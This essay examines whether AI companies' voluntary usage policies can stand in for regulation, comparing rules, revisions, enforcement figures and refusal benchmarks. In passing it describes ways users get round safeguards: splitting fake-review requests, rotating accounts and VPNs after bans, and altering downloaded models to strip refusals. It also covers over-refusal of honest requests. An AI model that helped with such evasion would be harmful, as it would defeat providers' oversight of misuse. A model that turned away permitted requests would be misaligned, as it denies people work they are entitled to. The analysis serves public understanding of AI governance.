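# How credible are voluntary AI usage policies as a substitute for regulation?

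## What is a model usage policy, and what would it take to replace regulation?

A model usage policy, which some companies call an acceptable use policy, is an AI company's published rules on what customers and other users may do with its models. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, each have one and can close the account of anyone who breaks it. Many of the prohibitions repeat what criminal or consumer law already forbids, such as spreading malware or selling counterfeit goods. Others cover legal activities. For example, Anthropic does not allow erotic chats with Claude, though American law generally leaves adults free to have them.

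In the United States, such private rules cover much of what regulation might cover, so it matters whether anyone can rely on them. A promise is credible if outsiders have reason to expect a company to keep it even when the company would gain by breaking it. AI companies make several kinds of promises to different people, and the usage policy is only one of them.

### Four kinds of private rule

A usage policy governs the people who use a company's models. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to anyone who submits inputs to the company's products, including people chatting on the website, developers writing apps, businesses that buy access through a cloud provider, and the end users of whatever those businesses build. Anthropic alone writes the policy and can change it, which it does about once a year. It can also make exceptions for government customers, through contracts that tailor the restrictions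 to the customer's mission, if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate.

A refusal standard sets out which requests a model should decline, and the company tries to train the model to follow it. OpenAI's standard is the Model Spec, and Anthropic's is its constitution. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) separates a small set of hard rules, which neither users nor developers can override, from a larger set of defaults, which they can. The hard rules mostly concern catastrophic risk, direct physical harm and lawbreaking, while the defaults cover matters such as tone and objectivity. Constantin reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) that most rules were still adjustable defaults after OpenAI rewrote the Model Spec in October 2026. The standard also limits refusals. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a business plan for a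 tobacco company, and the model should write it without asking the user to justify the venture.

Employees write these standards. Anyone at OpenAI may propose a change to the Model Spec, dozens of people have contributed text, and a group drawn from several departments approves the result. Amanda Askell of Anthropic wrote most of *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which states that some models for specialised uses do not fully fit it. A refusal standard does not bind a model as a contract binds a customer, because it is a training target and training can miss it. A model may therefore help a user break the usage policy, or refuse a request that the policy allows.

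A safety framework is a company's published plan for testing its models for dangerous capabilities and responding if it finds them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, covers risks from the most advanced capabilities and the safeguards those risks call for. A safety framework binds only the company that writes it, and the company can change it unless a statute fixes its contents.

The leading AI companies signed a joint pledge, a set of voluntary safety commitments, at the White House on 29 September 2026. Older industries have developed such pledges much further. The Canadian chemical industry's Responsible Care programme began in 1979 with a one-page, non-binding statement of good intentions, as Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop recount in *Responsible Care* (2004). A dozen members of the producers' association signed it in 1983. Others held back, partly because their lawyers feared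 that a judge might use the statement as a standard of due diligence after an accident. In 1984, there was a lethal gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and a poll revealed wide public distrust of the industry. The association then made commitment to the statement a condition of membership, and over the next decade it added six detailed codes, internal audits and external verification. A joint pledge binds only the firms that join, but no single member can rewrite it, whereas a company can rewrite its own usage policy, refusal standard or safety framework.

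### One request, from contract to ban

Suppose a marketing agency wants five thousand glowing reviews of a hotel chain, all from guests who do not exist.

Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) make the usage policy part of the agreement with each user, so a prohibited request is a breach of contract even before any software examines it. The policy explicitly prohibits fake reviews, along with sockpuppets (false online identities) and astroturfing (fake grassroots support). It also forbids users to build tools for such campaigns or to sell them as a service, which would cover the agency's business as well as its individual requests. An earlier Anthropic policy already barred "deceptive or misleading comments or reviews".

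The agency sends its request to the model anyway. If the request is blunt, a model that has learned when to refuse should decline. The agency is more likely to succeed if it asks for one review at a time. OpenAI explains that a model can rely only on what it can observe in the current interaction, and that it rarely has information about the user's full situation or how the text will be used later. An honest guest might also want help writing one warm paragraph about a hotel. The harm comes largely from the number of reviews, which no single conversation reveals.

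Software outside the model has a better chance of catching misuse than the model itself. Anthropic runs real-time safeguards that can block an output, and separate monitoring that looks for violations. This monitoring can detect patterns across an account, such as thousands of similar requests in a week, and Anthropic also prohibits spreading similar requests over several accounts to avoid detection. OpenAI once relied more on checks before launch. According to the changelog in its *Usage policies*, OpenAI stopped making developers wait for approval of their applications in October 2022, and two weeks later it stopped requiring them to register their applications. It switched to a mix of automated and manual monitoring, so it generally learns of misuse after it has begun.

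A person may review a flagged account. According to OpenAI's *Transparency and content moderation*, its reviewers consider legal requirements, the severity of the violation and any earlier violations, and can warn the user, restrict the account or terminate it. Anthropic's responses are similar, with throttling (slowing the user's access) as an intermediate step. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). Under a clause of OpenAI's policy that ConductAtlas reproduces, users who think a ban is mistaken can appeal to the company.

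After a ban, our agency can try a rival company or download a model and run it on its own computers. The hotel across the street, which lost bookings because of the fake reviews, did not sign the contract, cannot appeal, and will probably never learn which model wrote them.

A US case involved almost the same request. In September 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, sued Rytr, a company that sold AI writing tools. The agency alleged that Rytr gave its customers the means to deceive, because its tool produced reviews with specific details unrelated to anything the user had typed, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*. Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation* reports the agency's allegation that some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of reviews. In December 2024 a consent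 order banned Rytr from offering any service for generating reviews, with two commissioners dissenting.

The FTC, under new leadership, set the order aside a year later, in December 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025), the agency said that the original complaint had failed to support a violation and that federal policy now required agencies to remove undue burdens on AI innovation. Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr* notes that about half an hour after that announcement, the FTC announced warning letters to ten companies about possible breaches of its Consumer Review Rule, which prohibits fake reviews. Fox Rothschild's *FTC Dismissal of Settlement with AI Company Signals Shift in Enforcement Focus* (2026) interprets the two steps together as a shift in focus from the technology to the people who publish the reviews. Federal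 law therefore still applies to the agency in our example, alongside the usage policy, but it largely no longer constrains the company whose model writes the text, so whether to stop such requests is mostly a matter of that company's own policy.

### What private governance lacks

Private governance means rules that companies or associations, rather than the state, make and enforce, such as American film ratings. These rules can be strict, and a company can often revise them before a legislature could meet. The fake reviews example shows most clearly what they lack compared with regulation.

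Regulation normally binds every firm in a market, including unwilling ones. Anthropic's prohibition doesn't stop a competitor from taking the agency's business. Joint pledges cover more firms, but not all of them. The Canadian chemical association's members had more than 90 percent of the country's chemical manufacturing capacity in 1994, yet Moffet and colleagues point out that many small speciality manufacturers, and hundreds of firms that blend chemicals into other products, remained outside. A pledge also invites free riding, in which a firm benefits from a shared code's reputation without bearing the cost of complying.

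Regulation also comes with outside inspectors. The staff who enforce a usage policy work for the company and monitor its customers. Nobody with comparable access checks whether the company enforces its rules against a customer who pays well. Under the policy, a user can lose an account for breaking the rules, but the company faces no fine for failing to enforce them.

A federal agency that wants to change a regulation must ordinarily publish a proposal, take comments and give reasons, and a court can strike down the result. OpenAI invites public comment on the Model Spec and has changed it in response, but the company decides which comments to act on. Regulation can also offer redress to injured people through complaints, compensation or the courts, whereas the appeals in a usage policy serve only users who have lost access.

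Regulation does not always meet this description. Inspectors miss violations, penalties can be trivial, and the Rytr order shows how quickly a change of government can undo a decision. A fair comparison is between usage policies and regulation as agencies actually practise it. Even so, the Rytr reversal left outsiders with a complaint, written dissents, and an order explaining the agency's reasons, all of which they can challenge. A company that decides to tolerate a use it previously blocked does not have to produce any such documents.

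### Substitute, complement or stopgap

People who defend usage policies may have any of three claims in mind, and evidence for one often does duty for another.

The most ambitious claim is that policies can substitute for regulation, so that a legislature need not act. For this to be true, the policies must work without any law behind them, even when a company has a great deal to gain by ignoring misuse. A more modest claim is that policies complement regulation by adding detail, speed or technical means that the law lacks. This requires only that law and policy together do better than law alone. Anthropic presents parts of its own policy this way. Where its models help to produce medical advice or hiring decisions, it requires a qualified person to review the output, and it adds that these requirements "do not replace local legal requirements and restrictions". But in a place that has no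 law on the matter, Anthropic's requirement is the only rule.

A voluntary code that complemented regulation can easily be mistaken in hindsight for a substitute. Members of the Canadian chemical association cut their emissions other than carbon dioxide by 63 percent between 1992 and 1999. Moffet and colleagues credit Responsible Care, the association's voluntary code, with spreading the cuts beyond the leaders to all members, but they also list compulsory reporting, government-sponsored programmes and legislated targets among the causes. This is decent evidence that a voluntary code can help when the state is also pressing for cuts, but weak evidence about what the code would have done alone.

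The remaining claim is that policies are a stopgap that protects the public until regulation arrives. This works only if the policies do not delay that regulation, a condition that supporters of the claim tend to leave unstated. The Canadian association adopted its programme partly because it hoped to forestall restrictive regulation. A company can have that motive and still sincerely improve its conduct, and a legislature that sees the improvement may well move on to other issues.

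### Four tests of a credible policy

Each claim depends on whether a company will keep its rules under pressure. To judge that, it helps to ask whether a rule is clear, whether outsiders can see if the company keeps it, whether the company faces consequences for breaking it, and whether the rule is hard to weaken quietly.

A rule is clear enough if two strangers, given the same facts, would usually agree on whether someone had broken it. A ban on "fake reviews" does well by this test. In an October 2025 copy of OpenAI's *Usage policies*, readers have to infer that ban from "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation", but can do so easily. Refusal standards are harder to make clear because they must guide a model through borderline requests. OpenAI uses worked examples to provide this guidance, but the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) that many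 of the new ones have answers too obvious to teach anything about difficult cases.

Outsiders can check compliance with some rules more easily than others. Anyone with an account can ask a model for fake reviews and record what happens. OpenAI has also released a set of test scenarios for comparing its models' behaviour with the Model Spec, and concedes that its models do not yet fully reflect the document. Account reviews are harder to check because they happen inside the companies. Anthropic's 1.45 million bans show that it enforces something on a large scale, but outsiders cannot judge how well without knowing how many violators escaped.

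A ban penalizes the user, but a usage policy's credibility depends on what the company loses if it breaks its own word. A joint pledge has an advantage here, at least in principle, because the group can expel a member. The Canadian association, for example, asked one member to leave for failing to carry out the programme's public outreach requirements. No one can expel a company from its own usage policy. Customers may leave, journalists may write about the lapse, and a court or agency may decide that the company misled the public, but only if somebody finds out first.

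Published usage policies are harder to weaken quietly than one might expect. Anthropic announced its latest revision in *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) on 8 October 2026, five weeks before it took effect. The company links to the previous version from the current one and undertakes to email business customers when the policy changes. The announcement presents most of the changes as clarifications, but outsiders could compare the texts. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, identified two places where the rules had loosened: Anthropic had removed a blanket ban on personalised vote targeting and taken journalism off the list of high-risk uses. These measures made the revision hard to miss, though they gave no one outside Anthropic the power to stop it. Some other controls are easier to change unnoticed. Companies also steer their models with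 system prompts, which are standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation begins. These can change rapidly, as an article in Lawfare points out, and while Anthropic publishes its own, other AI companies keep theirs private.

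## What do the policies forbid, and who can change them?

AI developers differ a good deal over what to forbid. In *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), Kevin Klyman of Stanford University identified 127 distinct restrictions across the usage policies of 30 developers. Some developers had much longer lists than others, and Klyman warned that a business building on several models could face conflicting rules.

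*AI Risk Categorization Decoded* (Zeng, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) compares 16 company policies with eight government policies from the European Union, the United States and China. It extracts the risks that each policy names and arranges them in a four-level taxonomy, AIR 2024, with 314 categories at the most detailed level. The number of risks a policy names measures how specific it is, not how strict, because a one-line ban on anything illegal adds a single entry however much conduct it covers. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI have all rewritten their policies since the two studies appeared.

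### Five topics compared

OpenAI's current policy took effect on 20 November 2026, eight days after Anthropic's. xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, now publishes its rules under the name SpaceXSI, and its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) dates from August. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is the oldest and shortest of the four.

| What the company restricts | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | SpaceXSI |
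|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Designing or making any weapon, including targeting software | Developing, procuring or using any weapon | No specific rule | Biological, chemical and mass-destruction weapons |
| Surveillance | Tracking people without consent, live or from stored data | Unauthorised monitoring or profiling; live biometric identification in public | Tracking or monitoring people without consent | No general rule, but bans on stalking, doxing and invading privacy |
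| Elections | Deception, voter suppression and disruption | The same, plus campaign messaging at scale | Misleading claims about democratic processes | No specific rule |
| Sexual content | All explicit content | Non-consensual content and anything that sexualises minors | Pornography | Sexual depictions of real people and anything that sexualises children |
| Medical and legal advice | Needs review by a qualified person, and disclosure of AI use | Tools that give others licensed advice need a professional's involvement | Deceptive claims of expertise | No specific rule, but a ban on high-stakes automated decisions |

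Anthropic and OpenAI both forbid helping even a licensed gunmaker design a hunting rifle. SpaceXSI names only weapons that could kill on a large scale, so it would probably allow this. Whether Google allows it depends on whether a lawful rifle design counts as content that facilitates violence. OpenAI also bans help with the "procurement, or use" of weapons, which, read literally, would stop a hunter from asking where to buy the finished rifle, whereas Anthropic's ban on purchases covers only illegal ones.

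The policies differ just as much on elections. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, a help page that defines "political campaigning", rules out segmented messages, such as a mayoral candidate's emails to renters about rents and to homeowners about property taxes, "even if a human reviews them before they are sent". The candidate may still use ChatGPT to draft a speech, because a person will deliver it. OpenAI says the limits are meant to give the public and governments more time to adapt to AI. The other three companies have no rule against tailored campaign emails, as long as they don't mislead recipients about their content or source.

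Anthropic has the strictest policy on sexual content. Its ban on depicting "sexual intercourse or sex acts" is broad enough to cover a love scene in a literary novel. Google bans content created for "pornography or sexual gratification", but it may make exceptions for art. OpenAI's usage policy has no general ban on erotica for adults, so whether ChatGPT will write it depends on the refusal standard and the product's settings. SpaceXSI also has no general ban, but it explicitly prohibits "undressing or nudifying real persons".

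OpenAI has recently narrowed its rule on professional advice. The October 2025 version, quoted in the law firm Baker Donelson's client alert *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, prohibited the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license" unless a professional was appropriately involved. The firm noted that people could still ask ChatGPT legal and medical questions, and it interpreted the October change mainly as an attempt to limit OpenAI's liability. The current rule applies to people "building or offering AI tools" that advise others. It clearly doesn't cover a tenant who asks about her own eviction notice, so the text is now closer to how people were already using the product.

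Meta and the Chinese developer DeepSeek have both released models that anyone can download and run, so they attach their usage rules to a licence. Meta's 2025 policy for its Llama 4 models prohibits military uses, gun development and the "unauthorized or unlicensed practice of any profession". DeepSeek's licence for its V3 model, released in December 2024, ruled out "military use in any way". Less than a month later, DeepSeek released its R1 model under the MIT licence, a standard open-source licence that doesn't restrict uses. DeepSeek has separate terms for its app and website, but they don't cover downloaded copies of R1.

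### Precise rules and elastic ones

A rule's clarity depends largely on whether it describes an observable act. OpenAI forbids "real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces", and two strangers could usually agree on whether a camera system did that. Several of OpenAI's surveillance rules closely follow the list of prohibited practices in the European Union's AI Act, so some of the most precise private rules get both their precision and their gaps from public law. For example, OpenAI bans predicting whether someone will commit a crime based "solely" on personal traits or profiling, which leaves room for a system that also considers a past arrest.

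Anthropic clarifies its surveillance rule by listing permitted uses, including aggregated analysis and fraud checks that account holders have agreed to. In *Claudes neue Usage Policy*, Cornelißen (2026) explains that a workplace software feature that analyses individual employees' messages needs a proper basis in consent or law, while a report on the whole workforce that identifies nobody raises no difficulty.

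Other rules depend on a vague word. SpaceXSI tells its users to "be a good human". OpenAI requires "appropriate involvement" by a licensed professional without defining it. Anthropic goes further and says the reviewer must have relevant training or experience, the authority to change the recommendation, and a licence where the law requires one. The reviewer must also review the output "meaningfully", but a doctor who approves two hundred AI diagnoses in an afternoon could claim to have done so. Anthropic is more exact about when review is unnecessary. Where the law permits, an insurer may pay a claim in full on Claude's recommendation alone, but a person must review a refusal or a partial payment.

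Companies can write very precise rules when their own business is at stake. OpenAI's rule against using its models to train competing ones lists labels, scores, rankings, rubrics and corrections, and it applies even to people who never train the resulting model. OpenAI says this is for safety, because a copied model could have the original's capabilities without its safeguards. SpaceXSI goes further and forbids using Grok to develop any product that competes with the company.

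### Anthropic's October 2026 revision

The October revision is the fifth version of the usage policy that Anthropic lists, after one in 2023, two in June 2024 and one in September 2025. Anthropic describes the changes as clarifications, which is fair for many of them. For example, its bans on fake accounts and fabricated news sites had been spread across sections on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation. Anthropic gathered them into one section on deceptive campaigns after finding that state media outlets, propaganda offices and commercial firms had been using Claude for such campaigns.

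Clarifications can still have practical effects. Cornelißen observes that once a rule is explicit, a customer or a company's own lawyers can hold a product team to it. Under the new text, the ban on tracking people explicitly covers "previously collected data", so a firm can't avoid the ban by searching last year's chat logs instead of watching people live. The new text also explicitly covers software for aiming weapons, and the arming of drones.

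Some of the changes added new restrictions rather than just clarifying old ones. A factory that lets Claude control a robot arm without approving each movement must now have a qualified person who can stop the arm at any time. The arm must stop or hold a safe position if it loses its connection to Claude, and something other than the model must enforce limits on the arm's speed and force. Another new rule forbids "sustained and needless" abuse of the models.

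Anthropic also gave itself more freedom to act against customers. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) provided for action if the company "discovered" a violation, and Rijo shows that the 2025 version still required it to "learn" of one. Now Anthropic only has to "suspect" that a customer may have broken the rules. The policy does, however, list warnings among the possible responses and say that a blocked output doesn't by itself indicate a violation. The lower threshold may let Anthropic stop real abuse sooner, but it also makes it harder for a customer to show that a suspension was unjustified.

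Anthropic has most clearly relaxed its rules on elections. In June 2024, it banned both lobbying and advocacy for political candidates. In 2025 it narrowed the ban to deception, disruption and voter targeting, saying users had found the blanket approach too restrictive. The new version also drops the rule against "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data". The mayoral candidate's emails to renters would probably have broken the 2025 policy but are acceptable under the new one. The change permits something the company used to forbid, although Anthropic calls it a refocusing of its elections section.

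The other notable relaxation affects publishers. According to Rijo, the 2025 version treated automatically generated content for outside audiences as a high-risk use, so it required human review and a disclosure to readers that AI was involved. Neither requirement now applies to an ordinary news article. A website would still violate the rules on deception if it attributed AI-written articles to an invented reporter, but it might not if it published them unreviewed and without a byline, even if they contained many honest mistakes.

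Anthropic's general reasons for the revision are its models' growing capabilities, new patterns of misuse and customer feedback. Customers can point out confusing rules, but they also have an interest in looser ones, and the voters a campaign targets are mostly not consulted. Anthropic's *Election safeguards update*, from April 2026, does report work with three outside organisations, including The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, on how its models handle free expression and political conversations. That review concerned the models' behaviour, which falls under the refusal standard more than the usage policy.

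### Exceptions for chosen customers

Each of the four companies can also exempt people from some of its rules. Besides its tailored government contracts, Anthropic runs verification programmes in cybersecurity and the life sciences that give approved customers adjusted safeguards. A security researcher whose authorised work keeps triggering Claude's automatic blocks can apply to the cybersecurity programme. The policy already allowed this research, so the programme changes only what the software blocks.

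OpenAI allows case-by-case exceptions for "specific partners". It considers who the partner is, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's commitments to comply, and any approval covers only that partner and that use. OpenAI forbids national security, law enforcement and intelligence work without its approval. Even approved customers must keep human judgement over high-stakes decisions, including the use of force, and must respect OpenAI's principles on mass domestic surveillance.

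Google's exception is the broadest. Google may allow an otherwise prohibited use on educational, documentary, scientific or artistic grounds, or wherever "harms are outweighed by substantial benefits to the public". It added this language in December 2024 and said in *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* that the update introduced no new policies and did not affect enforcement. If so, Google was already making such exceptions without telling users. SpaceXSI lets people bypass its safeguards if they have the company's written consent or belong to an official red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses.

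Exceptions are often sensible, since a hospital studying self-harm or a museum documenting a massacre needs material that a general ban might block. But exceptions also make the rules less clear to outsiders. None of the four policies names a customer that has one, so someone who discovers an apparent violation can't tell whether the company missed it or had agreed to it in a private contract.

### Following the changes

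All four companies keep some public record of their earlier rules. OpenAI has the longest changelog, with 14 entries going back to February 2021, and it links to the previous version of its policy. Anthropic keeps its old policies online, each marked as archival. xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) is still on the company's website. When Google rewrote its policy in 2024, Search Engine Journal reported that the old and new versions were both public. Google's policy has been the most stable and has not changed since December 2024.

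A policy's changelog can omit important changes. In its January 2024 entry, OpenAI said it had made its policies "clearer" and more specific to each service, but did not mention that the same edit removed an explicit ban on "military and warfare" uses. Journalists noticed the removal by comparing the two texts. The full versions are therefore better evidence than the summaries. Some definitions are also kept outside the policy. OpenAI's help page on political campaigning has no changelog, so the company could change what counts as campaigning without editing the policy that bans it.

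The companies do not always give notice either. OpenAI published its latest revision 30 days before it took effect, slightly less notice than Anthropic gave for its October revision. But on 8 December 2026, less than four weeks after the October revision took effect, Anthropic changed its policy again, effective the same day. According to Anthropic's *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis*, customers may no longer use Claude to develop new ways of breaking widely used encryption, or to solve the mathematical problems on which its security relies. Anthropic made the change because AI models were rapidly improving at mathematics. It expected the accompanying safeguards to affect fewer than 0.006 percent of sessions on its Opus model, and applied them even to customers in its cybersecurity verification programme.

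Anthropic announced this change openly, and few legislatures could have acted so quickly on a new danger. But the speed also gave the people affected no chance to object or prepare. Much everyday encryption is secure only because nobody knows a fast way to factor very large numbers. A mathematician using Claude to look for such a method on 7 December would have broken no rule against it, but continuing the next day would have violated the policy.

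## How well are the policies enforced?

Anthropic could forbid new codebreaking research overnight, but a new rule changes little until the company can stop customers who ignore it. Companies enforce their rules by looking for users who break them and closing their accounts, and by training their models to refuse prohibited requests.

### How a company finds a rule-breaker

Checking usually starts with a filter, software that scores each request or reply for signs of prohibited use and flags or blocks those that score too high. Images of child sexual abuse are among the easier cases. Anthropic uses hash matching, which compares a digital fingerprint of each uploaded file with those of known abuse images. Because hash matching can't find new images, the company also runs a classifier, a program trained on examples to recognise such material.

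Rules about text rarely come with a list of known violations, so a filter has to classify each conversation, which is hard to do accurately when violations are rare. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is a request for fake reviews, and a filter catches 90 percent of those requests while wrongly flagging 1 percent of everything else. Out of a million conversations, it will correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag about 10,000. The company can make the filter less sensitive and miss more requests for fake reviews, or it can investigate the flagged accounts before acting.

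Companies can look further by examining the account's history, sometimes with a human reviewer. They can also act on complaints, and Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes using both automated detection and user reports. But user reports are little help against fake reviews, because the only user in the conversation is the person who asked for the reviews.

People whose accounts are banned can often open new ones. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probably Russian influence operation that returned after an earlier disruption and used ChatGPT to write video prompts, apparently for use with other AI models. Identity checks, like those in Anthropic's cybersecurity programme, make it harder to return, but location checks are much weaker. OpenAI does not allow access from Russia, yet Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian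 and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that Russian operators reached ChatGPT through VPNs, which make a connection appear to come from another country.

### Eleven million bans

Anthropic banned 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024, according to its *Platform Security* (2025), and 690,000 in the first half of 2025. In the first half of 2026, it banned 11.4 million, nearly eight times as many as in the previous six months.

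An outsider can't tell whether the recent rise in bans reflects better enforcement. Anthropic may have become better at detecting abuse, but it may also have gained users or attracted more abuse, and one person who signs up a thousand times could account for a thousand bans. The totals may also not measure the same thing. In 2025 Anthropic described them as enforcement of its usage policy, while the 2026 page also mentions breaches of its terms of service and its rules on supported regions. The page gives no breakdown by reason, so some of those 11.4 million users may have been banned only for connecting from an unsupported country.

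A bigger problem is that the number of violators Anthropic missed is unknown. If every ban was deserved, the 11.4 million bans in those six months caught 95 percent of violators if 12 million accounts broke the rules, but 10 percent if 114 million did. The drop in bans in early 2025 is just as hard to interpret, since it could have come from better behaviour or from less vigilance. An auditor with access to a random sample of conversations could estimate the number missed, but Anthropic's page offers no such estimate.

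Appeals provide some evidence about the opposite mistake of banning people who did nothing wrong, although Anthropic decides the appeals itself. Users filed 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans, or about 11 per 100 appeals. *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately* quotes company figures for the previous six months of 1,700 reversals from 52,000 appeals, or only about 3 per 100. Anthropic may have made more mistakes in 2026, or it may have become more willing to admit them. The true number of wrongful bans could be well above 42,000, because someone who can open a new account in two minutes has little reason to appeal.

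The child safety figures are somewhat easier to check, because each report goes to an outside body, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States. Anthropic submitted 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026. Hash matching produced 12,614 of them, the classifier produced 2,018, and 193 concerned grooming, trafficking and similar abuse. These add up to 254 fewer than the total, and the page doesn't explain the difference. About five in six reports therefore involved images that somebody had already identified. That share may accurately reflect what users upload, but known images are also the easiest to find.

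Companies supplement these totals with threat reports, which describe individual cases. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including surveillance, fraud and weapons development. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude misuse report*, notes links to China, Russia, Iran and Yemen. Anthropic says that it chose the most notable and novel cases and that they aren't typical. Only one case involved its Fable or Mythos classes of model, and that was illicit distillation, which means training another model on Claude's outputs. This may be because Anthropic protects those models better, or because their abusers are better at hiding.

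Even cases selected more systematically cover very little of a company's enforcement. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) analyses 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic banned more than a thousand times that many accounts, for all reasons, in the second half of 2025 alone.

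### Two campaigns that OpenAI caught

On 8 October 2026, OpenAI published a threat report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, about two influence campaigns whose accounts it had banned. In one, Russian operatives ran a fake research organisation in Latin America called the Social Research Center. It claimed to study the region's Indian diaspora and relations with India, and its local employees apparently did not know who they were working for. The operatives mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region.

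The other campaign came from Iran. Its operators invented seven journalists, used ChatGPT to polish their articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran, and pitched them to editors. Antoniuk reports that roughly a dozen outlets, one with almost 2 million Facebook followers, published or republished nearly 100 of the articles.

The Russians mostly used ChatGPT to write progress reports for their superiors, so they typed descriptions of their secret campaign into it while OpenAI was looking for such campaigns. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, says in NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) that this shortcut helped get them caught. A more careful group that used ChatGPT only to translate press releases would have given OpenAI much less evidence to find.

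The bans also came after much of the damage. The earliest Iranian article OpenAI found dates from July 2025, fifteen months before the report, although this doesn't show when the operators started using ChatGPT. The Russian operatives claimed to have posed as a Peruvian education authority in May 2026 and told schools to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. Peruvian and Polish media carried matching stories, and a Polish member of the European Parliament responded. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI rated the Russian campaign five on a six-point scale of reach, the first it had disrupted at that level. OpenAI also warned that the operatives took credit for events they had nothing to do with.

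Losing ChatGPT doesn't necessarily end a campaign. Employees produced most of the Social Research Center's original content, and AI-generated fakes were a minority of the Russian operatives' work. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reported a ban on accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" based in Israel. The institute's website stayed online and kept posting, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*. Groups like these can also switch tools, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that they may use different AI models at different stages of their work. The Iranian operators probably had more to lose from a ban, since Linvill thinks AI helped them write English that legitimate outlets would accept.

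Outsiders can sometimes confirm what a threat report claims. One of the invented journalists called himself an American freelance writer, but X's public account information showed that he had connected through an Android app for West Asia, and Instagram's showed an account based in Iran, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). Such details are good evidence that OpenAI exposed a real campaign, but they don't show how many others it missed. OpenAI has exposed 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years. That record is hard to judge without knowing how many operations used ChatGPT, since catching 30 out of 35 would be excellent and catching 30 out of 500 would be poor.

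OpenAI also chooses which cases to publish. In June 2026, it reported on foreign accounts that posed as Americans and joined the domestic debate over data centres. CyberScoop pointed out that OpenAI was not neutral, since it was raising money to build data centres. OpenAI didn't claim that foreigners were driving the opposition to data centres, and it gave the campaigns low scores for reach. Still, readers couldn't know whether it had found similar campaigns in favour of data centres.

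### Models that anyone can download

Filters, account reviews and bans require the company to run the model or to have some control over whoever does. If users download a model and run it on their own hardware, the developer can't read their requests and has no account to close. Meta, for example, would probably learn of a forbidden military use of Llama 4 only if the user or a third party revealed it. It could then withdraw the licence or sue, provided it could identify the user and find a court with jurisdiction. The downloaded copy would keep working in the meantime.

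A downloaded model keeps the refusals its developer trained into it, but anyone who has the files can alter the model. The licence therefore mainly restrains people who care about breaching it, such as a large company with lawyers and a reputation. DeepSeek's R1 lacks even that protection because its licence is unrestricted.

Many people use open models through a cloud provider, since large ones need expensive hardware. The provider can filter requests and close accounts under its own usage policy, much as OpenAI does. But the public then relies on the provider's diligence, and a customer who dislikes the provider's rules can run the same model elsewhere.

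### How to test a refusal

A refusal benchmark is a set of test requests that measures whether a model declines what it should. To build one from the ban on fake reviews, a tester first defines what counts as breaking the rule, then writes prompts. Some might ask bluntly for fifty reviews from invented guests, while others bury the same request in a marketing plan. The tester should also include harmless requests that look similar, such as one from an honest guest who wants help describing her stay. A person, or another AI model with written instructions, then judges whether each reply followed the rule. The score is the share of replies that did.

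The harmless requests matter because a model that refused everything would otherwise get full marks. The two kinds of error are best reported separately. Suppose a model refuses 95 of 100 requests for fake reviews and also 20 of 100 requests from honest guests. Its combined score is 87.5 percent, which sounds respectable, but readers can't tell from that score that the model turns away one honest guest in five.

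A benchmark made of ordinary requests mostly measures how a model responds to people who ask once and accept the answer. Determined users can get round refusals, so even a high score is limited evidence that a policy is enforced.

AIR-Bench 2024, an early benchmark, tested models on the risk categories of the AIR 2024 taxonomy. Developers have since replaced those models, so the benchmark is now mainly of historical interest. It also drew on the rules of many companies and governments, so a model could lose marks for doing something its own developer allowed.

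### Testing models against their own developers' rules

*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models followed their developers' rules. The researchers divided documents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google into 118 statements of how a model should behave. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then generated situations to test each statement and wrote matching prompts, and the researchers kept 20 prompts per statement, or 2,360 in total. One statement in OpenAI's Model Spec is that models should be rationally optimistic. In one test of this rule, a student who had failed an exam wanted encouragement, and GPT-4.1 broke it by making unrealistic guarantees.

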